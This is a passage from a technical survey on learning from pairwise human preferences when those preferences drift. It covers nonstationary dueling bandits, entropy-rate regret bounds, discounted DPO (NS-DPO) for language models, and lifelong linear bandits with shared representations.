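| B | ½ − ε | ½ | ½ + ε | ½ + ε | ½ | ½ − ε |
| C | 0 | ½ − ε | ½ | 1 | ½ + ε | ½ |

A fair coin decides before each round which matrix applies. A is best under P⁺ and C is best under P⁻, and whichever is best wins every comparison with the other. B is always second, only ε behind the best. If ε is less than 1/√T, B's losses over n rounds are less than √n, so B never has significant regret and L̃ = 0. An assistant that always showed B would lose less than 1,000 in a million rounds.

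The learner can't find out that B is the safe option. When it compares A with B, A wins with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, depending on the coin, which averages to ½. When it compares A with C, A is either certain to win or certain to lose, which also averages to ½. The average is again ½ when it compares B with C. Because the coin is tossed anew each round, all the learner's feedback looks like tosses of a fair coin, whichever options it compares.

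In a second environment, B and C swap roles, with C safe and B alternating between best and worst. The feedback is still a series of fair coin tosses, so the learner must behave the same way, on average, in both environments.

- A round has two places for outputs, so there are 2T places in the run. An option that alternates between best and worst has an average margin of ¼ against it, and because regret averages the two margins, each place it fills adds ⅛.
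- If the learner's regret in the first environment is below T/8, it gives A and C fewer than T places between them. B therefore gets more than T places.
- In the second environment, B also gets more than T places, but each of them now adds ⅛, so the regret is more than T/8.

So every learner has a regret of at least T/8 in one of the two environments, which is 125,000 over a million rounds. The printed proof leaves out the ½ in the regret formula in some steps, which changes the intermediate figures but not the T/8 bound.

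The result is consistent with the earlier bounds, because the matrix changes in about half of all rounds and both S and V_T are proportional to T. It is more discouraging than the earlier example in which a coin chose the better of two arms. No choice did well in that example, whereas here one of the three options, B, is nearly perfect throughout, and no amount of preference feedback identifies it. Numerical rewards would, because B's average reward would be clearly higher than A's or C's.

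### Two conditions that make learning possible again

If people prefer a to b and b to c in a given round, the two conditions limit the margin of a over c in terms of the other two margins.

- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** The margin of a over c is at least as large as the larger of the other two margins.
- **The stochastic triangle inequality.** The margin of a over c is at most the sum of the other two.

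Under both conditions, if a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, then a must beat c between 70% and 80% of the time. P⁺ satisfies the first condition but violates the second, because A beats C by a margin of ½ while the other two margins are only ε.

Suk and Agarwal also give a version of the counterexample that satisfies only the triangle inequality. One option always loses to both others by ε, and the other two take turns winning every comparison between them. The first option's disadvantage is too small to detect, so regret is again at least T/8. Neither condition alone therefore guarantees learnability.

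With both conditions, a safe arm can stand in for the unknown best one. If w is the best arm, any two arms b and c satisfy

margin of w over c ≤ 2 × (margin of w over b) + (margin of b over c)

When b is safe, it loses to w by only a small margin on average. If c loses to w by a large margin, it must then also lose clearly to b, and comparing b with c reveals this. The inequality fails in the counterexample because A can lose to C by ½ while losing to B by only ε.

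The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. Kleine Buening and Saha say the same of any model in which the chance of winning is a symmetric, increasing function of the difference in utility. However, the triangle inequality also requires that function to flatten as the difference grows, as the logistic function does. People's preferences may not follow this pattern when small differences are hard to notice. For example, people might prefer a short answer to a medium one 51% of the time and a medium answer to a long one 51% of the time, but the short answer to the long one 65% of the time. The triangle inequality would allow at most 52% for the last comparison.

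Strong transitivity is also doubtful when some answers are near copies of each other. Suppose answer C is answer B with a small mistake added, and A takes a different approach. Perhaps 95% of people would choose B over C. But people who like B's approach may still prefer C to A, so A might beat B 52% of the time and C only 54%. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time. Language models often produce near copies, so assuming strong transitivity seems especially risky for their outputs. Suk and Agarwal's simulations don't test either condition, because they draw all preferences from a Bradley–Terry model.

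Learning is still possible in some environments that violate the conditions, because ANACONDA's bound in terms of winner changes holds as long as each round has a Condorcet winner. But the learner loses the guarantee that it can ignore harmless changes of winner.

### An unknown number of switches in linear problems

ANACONDA and METASWIFT choose from a fixed list of K arms. In a linear bandit, the learner instead chooses a vector of d numbers, and its loss is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(d(1 + S)T), up to logarithms, where S is the number of switches in a sequence of benchmark actions. The algorithm doesn't need to know S. The benchmark sequence is fixed before the run, but the losses can depend on the learner's earlier actions.

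Their method runs N algorithms with different settings side by side. In each round it picks one at random, plays that algorithm's action and gives the feedback only to it. Each algorithm's regret against the zero action, which has no loss, is at most a constant. A badly tuned algorithm therefore adds little, and the total regret is close to that of the best-tuned one.

This depends on actions being unlimited in size. Each algorithm acts in only one round in N, so to match a benchmark it must compete with one N times as large. An assistant choosing among ten styles has no zero action and can't use a style N times as strongly. Rumi and colleagues cite a proof by Marinov and Zimmert (2021) that learners choosing from a finite set of policies can't achieve the corresponding rate when the opponent reacts to their choices. The result also applies to numerical losses, so it doesn't settle what is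 possible with comparisons.

### The entropy rate of the best action

A shift can be significant and still cause almost no regret if the system knows when it will happen. Suppose people prefer the terse style 60–40 during working hours and the step-by-step style 60–40 at other times, and the preference switches every 5,000 rounds. A million rounds contain 199 switches, all of them significant, and V_T is about 40. The shift rate gives a regret of about 45,000 and the drift rate about 74,000. An assistant that always showed the terse style would have a regret of 50,000.

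*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, by Seungki Min and Daniel Russo, measures unpredictability instead of counting changes. Their model is Bayesian. Preferences follow a random process whose probabilities the learner knows, so the best arm in each round is a random variable. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = − sum over x of p(x) ln p(x)

It is zero when the outcome is certain and ln K when K outcomes are equally likely. The entropy rate of the best action is the entropy of the whole sequence of best arms, divided by T. Equivalently, it is the average uncertainty about the best arm in a round for someone who knows the best arm in every earlier round. The learner doesn't have that knowledge, but the entropy rate still limits its regret:

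average regret ≤ √(Γ × entropy rate)

Γ is the information ratio, the largest value over all rounds of

(expected regret in the round)² / (information the round gives about the best arm)

The proof uses the fact that, when the information ratio is low, a round with a large expected regret must also give a lot of information. If round t gives information G_t, its expected regret is at most √(ΓG_t), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total over T rounds is at most √(ΓT × the sum of the G_t). The learner can't gain more information about the best arms than there was uncertainty about them, so this sum is at most the entropy of the whole sequence of best arms. Dividing the total regret by T gives the bound.

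The Thompson sampling algorithm chooses each arm with the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one. With K arms, its information ratio Γ is at most 2σ²K, where σ² bounds the noise in the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, σ² is ¼, so Γ is at most 5 with ten arms.

If the best arm never changes, the entropy of the sequence is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the bound on total regret over a million rounds is about 3,400, close to the 3,160 given by √(KT). If the best arm changes at random once every 100,000 rounds on average, the bound is 0.027 per round, compared with the earlier floor of 0.01. Most of the difference comes from a logarithmic factor. Min and Russo also construct problems in which no algorithm can do much better than their bound.

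With the working-hours timetable, the learner knows when the switches come but not which style is best in each period. Any of ten styles could be best during working hours and any of ten at other times, which gives at most 100 possible sequences, so the entropy of the whole sequence is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The bound on total regret is about 4,800, a tenth of the bound based on the number of shifts. If the learner also knew which style was best in each period, the entropy and the regret would be zero.

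The theorem covers rewards that the learner can calculate from what it observes. It doesn't directly cover comparisons, because their regret depends on how the outputs would have done against a winner that may not have been shown. But the timetable doesn't require the theorem, since an assistant can run one dueling bandit algorithm for working hours and another for the rest, each with fixed preferences and half the rounds. Their combined regret is about 2√(KT/2), or 4,500.

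Uncertainty about the best action can also be much lower than uncertainty about everything that changes. Min and Russo give the example of a news site that offers about 25 articles at a time, each for about 18 hours on average. An article is replaced about every 45 minutes, but the new one is only occasionally the best. Average regret therefore depends on how long articles last, not on how often the selection changes.

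The entropy rate shares a weakness with the count of winner changes. Two nearly equal arms that swap the lead at random can make it large, even though the choice between them hardly matters. Min and Russo therefore compare the learner with a benchmark that changes arms only when its current arm is more than D behind the best one. This benchmark loses at most D per round. With an average variation of v per round, its entropy rate is of order v/D, up to logarithms, so regret is at most about D + √(Γv/D) per round. The best D is about (Γv)^(1/3). Since Γ is proportional to K, the bound is then of order (Kv)^(1/3), which is the drift rate again.

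### What the learner has to know in advance

The prior in these results is an assumption about how preferences change, including how often the best style switches and whether switches follow a timetable. The learner must be given the probabilities of random switches, but not their times. Min and Russo suggest that a company could estimate such a prior from thousands of earlier experiments.

Thompson sampling is a poor choice when information goes out of date quickly, even if its prior is correct. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, illustrate this with two coins, each of which pays a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a new coin drawn the same way. One toss reveals which side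 the second coin lands on, but that information is usually useless a round later. Thompson sampling still tosses the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents per round on average, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents.

Their alternative, predictive sampling, works as follows in each round.

1. It draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards, given the evidence so far.
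2. It calculates what each arm would be expected to earn now if that future were the real one.
3. It chooses the arm with the highest expected reward.

Future tosses of the second coin give little information about the present toss, so the coin's estimate stays between about 0.25 and 0.75 and never reaches the first coin's 0.99. Predictive sampling therefore always tosses the first coin. When rewards don't change over time, predictive sampling behaves the same as Thompson sampling. An assistant that followed the same principle would use few comparisons to learn about a fad that will end before the answer is useful.

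But predictive sampling still relies on the prior, and Min and Russo's guarantee for Thompson sampling also assumes that the prior is right. If the prior is wrong, Thompson sampling no longer chooses each arm with its true probability of being best, so the limit on its information ratio doesn't apply. In the working-hours example, suppose preferences switch every 5,050 interactions instead of the assumed 5,000. An assistant that simply followed the assumed timetable would be right at first, wrong in every round around the halfway point, and right again at the end. Its regret would be about 50,000, as much as if it had always shown the terse style.

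A less confident prior protects against this but raises the regret bound. If the learner considers 1,000 possible timetables instead of one, the entropy of the whole sequence rises by at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and the bound on total regret rises from about 4,800 to about 7,600. The guarantee is then an average over the timetables, weighted by the probability the learner gives each one, so it offers little protection if the learner thinks the true timetable is very unlikely, and none if the true timetable isn't among the 1,000.

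## Drifting reward models and the training of language models

With ten styles, a learner can keep a separate estimate for each arm. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, and most of them never appear twice. Training on human feedback therefore treats the reward as a function of features. In the simplest version, a vector φ(x, a) of d numbers describes response a to prompt x, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

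r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a)

The features might be the length and tone of a response, or the activations in the last layer of the language model. The learner only has to estimate the d weights in θ, so a comparison of two responses also helps it score others with similar features.

The time-varying Bradley–Terry model gives the weights a value θ_t for each round:

P_t(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_t · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))))

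If the weight on length falls from 1 to −1, people who used to prefer longer answers come to prefer shorter ones, and this affects every prompt at once. The path length is the total distance that the weights travel:

P_T = the sum, over t = 2 to T, of ‖θ_t − θ_(t−1)‖

In the example, P_T is 2. The logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, so if every feature vector has length at most 1, a step of size s in the weights changes a preference probability by at most s/2. V_T is therefore at most half of P_T.

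### Discounting old comparisons

Discounting reduces the weight of old comparisons gradually, whereas a restart discards them all at once. At each time step, the learner multiplies the weight of every past comparison by a number γ slightly below 1, so a comparison k steps old counts γ^k as much as a new one. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the learner's effective memory in steps. With γ = 0.95, that is 20 steps. A comparison from 20 steps ago counts 36% as much as a new one, and one from 100 steps ago counts 0.6%.

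As with the block length for restarts, the best memory length balances noise against outdated comparisons. With one comparison per step and a memory of m steps, the error from noise is about 1/√m. If the weights move by v per step, the error from outdated comparisons is about vm. The sum is smallest when m is about v^(−2/3), which leaves an error of about v^(1/3). This is consistent with the V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate for restarts. For a drift of one millionth per step, the best memory is about 10,000 steps, or γ = 0.9999.

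### NS-DPO

The usual training objective for language models rewards responses that people prefer and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this training:

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π gives the model's probability for each response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, which is zero when the two models are the same. The model that maximizes J gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this relation. It treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the language model's implicit reward for a response and fits that reward to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

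Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount to DPO and call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It minimizes

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) ln σ(h_i)

h_i = β ln[π(a_i)/π_ref(a_i)] − β ln[π(b_i)/π_ref(b_i)]

In comparison i, made at time t_i, a person preferred a_i to b_i. T is the present time, and σ is the logistic function. Each comparison moves the model toward the preferred response, with a weight proportional to the comparison's discount and to the model's current probability for the opposite judgment. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

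NS-DPO learns from a fixed, time-stamped dataset and doesn't choose which responses people compare. Its regret bound therefore covers a single moment instead of a whole run. It limits how much reward the trained model loses at time T compared with the model that would maximize J under the preferences of time T. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The time-varying Bradley–Terry model is correct, and training adjusts only d weights on fixed features. In practice, fine-tuning changes the features too.
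- The path length stays below a known limit, which here takes the place of P_T.
- The number of comparisons at each time step stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.
- The reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.

The proof splits the error in the weights into a learning part, caused by noise, and a tracking part, caused by comparisons made under earlier preferences. With γ = 1 − √(P_T/(dT)) and n comparisons, the regret is at most of order d √P_T / n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Son and colleagues note that standard offline methods achieve a rate of n^(−1/2) when rewards are fixed. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data when preferences drift, compared with four times as much when rewards are fixed.

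If preferences drift at a steady v per time step, P_T grows with the dataset, so the short formula increases with n and is useless. The full inequality in the theorem is tighter. With the same γ and the other constants set to 1, it levels off at about (dv)^(1/4) + d√v however long the record is, which is again the floor under constant change.

### How NS-DPO did in experiments

Son and colleagues first tested the method on simulated preferences with 16 possible responses and eight weights. The data covered 100 time steps with 20 comparisons each, and the weights rotated by 90 degrees during the middle third. NS-DPO and a sliding window both predicted the final preferences much better than DPO did. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps than the window, and its final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. However, the experiment mainly tested recovery after a change, because preferences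 stayed fixed during the last third and comparisons from before then carried less than 3% of the weight even with γ = 0.9.

The other experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, with simulated changes over 100 time steps. The baselines were DPO, a related method called IPO, and a version of DPO with the time step written into the prompt. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response.

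| Dataset | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on world affairs | Gradual, from the opinions of US respondents to those of German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | NS-DPO above 60%, stationary methods about 55% |
| UltraFeedback, 10,000 training comparisons | Sudden, from one reward model's labels to another's at step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO above 50% throughout, and up to 20 points ahead |
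| Helpful and Harmless, 15,000 training comparisons | Sudden or gradual, from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead of DPO under gradual change |

NS-DPO's advantage over DPO was largest when the change came late and reversed most labels. If every label reverses at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect current preferences, so DPO learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO gives the recent comparisons about 65% of the total weight, enough to outweigh the rest. DPO did about as well as NS-DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and NS-DPO did no worse than DPO when preferences never changed. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

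These results show that discounting can work in a real language model, but the conditions were favourable. For the Helpful and Harmless data, the formula for γ used the date of the change, which a system in use wouldn't know. Comparisons from before that date got less than 1% of the weight of a new one. The main language model experiments also didn't include a sliding window, the strongest competing method in the simulation. The preference shifts in these experiments came from switching reward models or blending the survey answers of two countries, not from people changing their minds.

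### When the learner chooses its own actions

A bound on total regret requires the system to choose outputs while it learns. The closest well-developed theory concerns generalized linear bandits. In each round, the learner picks an action with feature vector x and receives a numerical reward with mean μ(θ_t · x), where μ is a known curve such as the logistic function. A comparison fits this form if x is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, so methods for estimating θ_t carry over. The rule for choosing actions does not carry over, because the action with the highest reward would be the most lopsided comparison, such as the best response against the worst.

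*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) gives an algorithm whose computation per round doesn't grow with time. The algorithm stores only its current estimate of the weights and a d × d matrix that records how much information it has about each direction in feature space.

1. It discounts the matrix by γ.
2. It picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
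3. It sees the reward and adjusts its estimate, with larger steps in directions it knows little about.
4. It adds the new information to the matrix.

Earlier methods generally refit the weights to stored observations in every round. The new algorithm's dynamic regret is of order √κ d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) under drift and κ^(1/3) d^(2/3) S^(1/3) T^(2/3) under S shifts, where κ is again the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. The learner has to set γ using P_T or S to achieve these rates.

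Both rates are worse than those for K separate arms. For drift, the loss comes from the second term in

regret ≈ dT√(1 − γ) + P_T/(1 − γ)^(3/2)

If the exponent in that term were 1 instead of 3/2, the best γ would give a regret bound of P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). The extra 1/2 accounts for outdated observations that distort the estimate in directions the learner has rarely tried.

*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recovers the better rate when rewards are numerical and linear and P_T is known. The method restarts in blocks and treats the drift within a block as a small error in a model with fixed weights, so the calculation for restarts with K arms carries over. It also allows the available actions to differ in every round. This matters for language models because each prompt has its own possible responses, and the best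 response changes with the prompt even if people's preferences stay the same.

Lee and Oh simulated 5,000 rounds with five features and 30 new actions per round. In one test the weights moved once around a circle, and in the other they changed sign halfway through. Their algorithm had the lowest regret in both tests. However, they divided every method's theoretical uncertainty margin by five because the original margins were too cautious in practice.

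### The curvature factor

On the logistic scale, κ is 4 if all rewards are equal, about 10 if reward differences reach 2, and about 150 if they reach 5. Estimating a reward difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 comparisons if the true difference is near 0, but about 600 if it is 5.

With κ = 150, the factor √κ in Lee and Oh's drift bound is about 12. An earlier method for shifts has a bound without κ, but it relies on an optimization step that is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time, as Lee and Oh point out.

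For comparisons with a fixed reward, *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes κ from the leading term of the regret bound, even when the reward isn't a weighted sum of features. The algorithm first picks the response that its best-fitting reward function ranks highest. It then compares this with a response that has a high estimated reward but whose difference in reward from the first is still uncertain. In most rounds, the regret then depends only polynomially on the range of rewards. In rounds with large estimation errors, it still depends exponentially on the range, but the number of these rounds grows only as log T. A large shift in preferences could cause more such rounds, so the result may not hold when preferences keep changing.

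### Adjusting a continuous setting by comparison

Comparing two very similar outputs avoids the flat ends of the logistic curve. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) uses this to tune a vector w of continuous settings, such as the parameters that control how a language model samples its text. In each round, the method picks a random direction u, compares w + δu with w − δu, and moves w in the direction that is probably better according to the comparison. It also combines several copies of this procedure with different step sizes, so it doesn't need to know in advance how fast the best setting will move.

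The dynamic regret is of order T^(3/4) √(1 + P_T/D), where D is the width of the allowed range and P_T is the distance travelled by the best setting, not the distance travelled by the weights of a reward model. If the best setting crosses the whole range once in a million rounds, the rate gives about 45,000. A smaller δ makes each answer less informative about the slope, while a larger δ makes the estimate less accurate and the two settings worse. When the best setting stays fixed, δ of order T^(−1/4) balances these effects.

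Because δ doesn't depend on P_T, the bound is useful only if P_T grows more slowly than √T. Under steady drift, the bound grows faster than T. If P_T were known, the learner could increase δ to about (P_T/T)^(1/4), and the same formula would give regret of order T^(3/4) P_T^(1/4), the same growth as Lee and Oh's drift rate. The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two settings is never higher than the average of their losses. This is plausible for a single control over response length, but not for the weights of a neural network.

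### Much smaller regret when the reward is fixed

Regret can grow far more slowly when the reward is fixed and the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. In this setting, researchers usually measure regret as the shortfall in J, summed over rounds. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues that this regret is of order log T for greedy alignment, which refits the reward to all past comparisons and retrains the model without a bonus for uncertainty.

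The penalty has this effect because it makes the best model a smooth function of the reward. If the estimated rewards are off by a small amount e, the shortfall in J is about e²/(2β). After t comparisons, e is about 1/√t, so the shortfall is proportional to 1/t and its total over T rounds grows as ln T. Without the penalty, the shortfall is proportional to e and its total grows as √T. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

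But the constants can be enormous. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies a different algorithm that does explore, by favouring optimistic reward estimates. In its example, one response has reward 1 and two others have reward 0. With probability at least 16%, the algorithm keeps comparing the two bad responses and loses at least ½ per round for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward it considers possible. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, a value in the range that worked best for OpenAI's InstructGPT, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. Li and Yan's own algorithm instead compares a response from the current model with one from the previous model. For a fixed set of responses to a single prompt, they prove a regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small and has no exponential constants.

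Kang gets an even smaller regret by scoring only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The proof assumes that the best response leads every other by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers.

1. Because of the margin, a fitted reward function either picks the best response for almost every prompt or has a regret above some fixed minimum.
2. Any reward function with positive regret also predicts comparisons worse than the true one, by at least a fixed amount on average.
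3. The probability that such a function still fits the first t comparisons best therefore falls exponentially with t.
4. The sum of these probabilities stays finite however long the run is, and so does the total regret.

In simulations with six responses, total regret stopped growing after about 100 of 200 rounds, but this measure leaves out the losses from the randomly chosen responses that people see while giving feedback. When rewards lie between −1 and 1 and people compare two responses at a time, the regret bound contains a factor of exp(8/β). The simulations used β between ⅓ and 1. For β = 0.02, the factor exceeds 10¹⁷⁰, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

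### The step that needs a fixed reward

Kang's third step assumes that every past comparison is evidence about the same reward. If preferences reverse, a learner that weights all comparisons equally needs about as many new comparisons as it already has to recover. Its regret therefore depends on how long it had been running before the change, so no fixed limit on regret can hold. DEX3.S avoids the same slow recovery by keeping a minimum weight on every style.

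The same problem appears as an extra term in Lee and Oh's proof. With no fixed θ, they must compare how well the current weights θ_t and the earlier weights θ_s explain an observation from round s. The difference in fit, which they call loss drift, is zero when preferences are fixed. When preferences change, discounting keeps loss drift small by reducing the influence of old observations, but the noise then no longer averages out completely.

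None of these papers proves a dynamic regret bound for the objective J. NS-DPO comes closest, but its theorem concerns plain reward at a single moment. A rough calculation suggests what such a bound might look like. With steady drift v and the best memory length, the error in the rewards is about v^(1/3), so the shortfall in J would be about v^(2/3)/(2β) per round. For v = 10^(-6) and β = 0.02, the shortfall is 0.0025, compared with about 0.01 without the penalty. Total regret would again grow in proportion to T instead of log T.

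This estimate assumes that the system keeps receiving informative comparisons about every response. The penalty ensures this in principle because it never reduces a response's probability to zero, but at β = 0.02, a response whose estimated reward is 1 below that of the best response becomes e⁵⁰ times less likely relative to it than in the reference model. If people came to like that response, the system would almost certainly never collect the comparisons needed to detect the change.

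## New tasks: what carries over and what must be learned again

When users switch from asking for recipes to sending contracts for review, an assistant that learns their preferences from scratch incurs as much regret on contracts as it did on recipes. But people may judge both by some of the same qualities, in which case part of what the assistant learned from recipes should still help.

Lifelong regret adds up the regret of all tasks, with each task measured against the best choice for that task:

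lifelong regret = sum, over tasks n = 1 to N, of the regret in task n

This is dynamic regret with a benchmark that changes only when a new task begins, and the learner knows when that happens. Without transfer between tasks, a new task therefore adds as much regret as a shift at a known time, and the regret rate for shifts with K styles gives a total regret of about N√(Kτ).

We can see how much transfer can reduce regret by comparing the learner with a second system that is given what the tasks have in common from the start but must still learn the rest of each task. The second system's regret comes from learning the rest of each task. The learner's additional regret comes from learning what the tasks share, and only this additional regret can become negligible per task as tasks accumulate.

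### One learner inside another

*Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (Alquier, Mai and Pontil, 2016) gives a general scheme for prediction problems, called online-within-online because tasks arrive one after another and so do the examples within each task. All tasks share a representation, a function that turns an input into features, and each task has its own rule for turning features into a prediction. The learner starts with G candidate representations, weighted equally.

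1. When a task begins, the learner draws a representation at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. It runs an ordinary online algorithm on the features. In each round it makes a prediction, then sees the right answer and incurs a loss.
3. When the task ends, it works out the average loss that the same algorithm would have had with each of the other representations.
4. It multiplies each representation's weight by exp(−η × average loss), so representations that did badly become less likely in the next task.

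If losses lie between 0 and C, the expected average loss per round is at most

(average loss of the best representation, with the best rule for each task) + β(τ) + C√(ln G / (2N))

The middle term, β(τ), is the average regret of the algorithm that works within a task, and more tasks do not reduce it. It is typically about 1/√τ, but about 1/τ for some losses, such as squared error with a finite set of rules. The last term is the regret added by learning the representation. With 1,000 candidate representations and losses between 0 and 1, it is 0.19 per round after 100 tasks and 0.019 after 10,000.

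The right answer in step 2 could be a person's choice between two outputs, so the bound covers a reward model that predicts comparisons, but not an assistant that chooses the outputs. Step 3 requires a score for every representation, including those the learner didn't use. A reward model can calculate these scores afterwards because it has all the right answers. An assistant can't, because it would have shown people different outputs if it had relied on a different representation, and it has no judgments of those outputs.

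### Shared features in linear bandits

For learners that choose their own actions, the best-developed theory covers linear bandits with numerical rewards. In task n, an action with feature vector a gives a reward of a · θ_n plus noise, where θ_n is the vector of that task's d weights. The learner can choose any vector in an ellipsoid, for example any vector of length at most 1.

A simple method for a single task spends τ₁ rounds trying the d features one at a time, estimates θ_n, and plays the action that looks best for the rest of the task. Each weight gets τ₁/d trials, so its squared error is about d/τ₁, and the squared errors of all d weights add up to d²/τ₁. Near the best point of an ellipsoid the reward is almost flat, so an error of size e in the weights costs only about e² per round. This gives

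regret in one task ≈ τ₁ + τ × d²/τ₁

The sum is smallest at τ₁ = d√τ, where it is about d√τ. For d = 100 features and τ = 1,000,000 rounds, learning each task separately leads to a regret of about 100,000 per task, or 0.1 per round.

Now suppose that every θ_n is a combination of the same m directions:

θ_n = B w_n

The d × m matrix B is the same for all tasks, while w_n holds the m weights for task n. For the assistant, B might combine 100 measurements of a response into m = 5 qualities, such as thoroughness and warmth, which matter more in some tasks than in others. If B were known, the learner would need to explore only five directions, and its regret would be about m√τ, or 5,000 per task.

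*Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find B when all N tasks run at the same time. The learner first plays random actions in every task for d√(mτ/N) rounds. With 5,000 tasks, this is about 3,200 rounds each, too few for a good estimate of 100 weights. But the noise in the 5,000 rough estimates spreads over all 100 directions, while the true weights vary in only five. The learner puts the estimates in one table and recovers those five directions with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the table varies most. It then spends m√τ rounds learning each task's own weights. Total regret is of order Nm√τ + d√(mNτ), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

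### Why early tasks can mislead

A real assistant gets its tasks in sequence, and the early ones may not cover everything that matters later. Most of the theory rules this out by assuming task diversity, which requires that for any large enough group of tasks, the m-th largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices θ_n θ_nᵀ stays above a fixed positive number. The eigenvalues measure how large the θ_n are, on average, along each direction, so the assumption prevents any of the m shared directions from being missing or rare in such a group.

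Suppose instead that people care only about thoroughness in the first 2,500 tasks, and warmth begins to matter in task 2,501. A learner that has settled on one direction tries only actions along it. Its rewards then contain no information about warmth, so it can be wrong for the whole task without any sign of the error. If the part of θ_n that it misses has length b, the loss is about τb². For b = 0.1, this is 10,000, twice the loss from learning all five weights with known features.

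If the tasks are diverse, the learner can identify B early and rely on it afterwards. Under this assumption, an algorithm by Qin and colleagues (2022) achieves regret of order Nm√τ + dm√(τN). Duong, Wang and Zhang argue in *Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) that the assumption is hard to verify and may not hold in practice. They also find that Yang and colleagues' proof for simultaneous tasks assumes diversity without stating it. Yang and colleagues claim the same rate for tasks in sequence, but according to Duong and colleagues, the proof of that claim relies on a false inequality, which would imply that any two vectors of equal length are identical.

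Assuming that tasks are diverse seems especially risky for an assistant. People often start using a tool for one kind of work and only later try it on others, so the early tasks are likely to be similar.

### An algorithm that keeps checking

BOSS, the algorithm of Duong and colleagues, works without the diversity assumption. Like the scheme of Alquier and colleagues, it keeps weights on a list of candidate representations, which here are m-dimensional subspaces. Unlike that scheme, it evaluates them only in randomly chosen tasks.

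1. With probability p, the learner treats a new task as an exploration task. It ignores what it has learned about B, tries all d features for τ₁ rounds, and then acts on the resulting estimate of θ_n.
2. Otherwise it draws a subspace in proportion to the weights, explores only the m directions of that subspace for about m√τ rounds, and acts on what it finds.
3. After each exploration task, it roughly halves the weight of every subspace that lies too far from the estimate of θ_n.

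Because the exploration tasks are random, they soon reveal a new direction even if an opponent fixes the order of the tasks. One candidate on the list is always close to the true subspace and so keeps its weight. When bad candidates hold most of the weight, each exploration task removes a large part of their weight. The learner therefore needs about dm such tasks, up to logarithmic factors, before most of the weight is on good candidates.

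Apart from Nm√τ, the cost of learning each task with good features, the regret has three parts:

- **Exploration.** About Np tasks each spend τ₁ rounds on all d features, which costs Npτ₁.
- **Tolerance.** The estimates of θ_n have a squared error of about d²/τ₁, so the learner can't reject a subspace that is off by less than this. Over N tasks of τ rounds, the cost is Nτd²/τ₁.
- **Wrong subspaces.** Finding a good subspace takes about dm exploration tasks, and there are about 1/p tasks for each of these. In the worst case the learner loses τ in every one, or τdm/p in total.

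The first two parts are equal when τ₁ = d√(τ/p), and each is then Nd√(τp). This equals the third part when p is about (m√τ/N)^(2/3). Substituting these values gives the main terms of the theorem, and limits on p and τ₁ add two more:

lifelong regret ≈ Nm√τ + N^(2/3) τ^(2/3) d m^(1/3) + Nd² + τmd

The table gives the regret per task for d = 100, m = 5 and τ = 1,000,000, without constants or logarithms.

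| | N = 5,000 tasks | N = 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each task learned separately | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks in sequence, no diversity assumption | 100,000 (no gain) | 33,000 |
| Tasks in sequence, diverse | 12,000 | 5,500 |
| Simultaneous tasks, diverse | 8,200 | 5,200 |
| Shared features known in advance | 5,000 | 5,000 |

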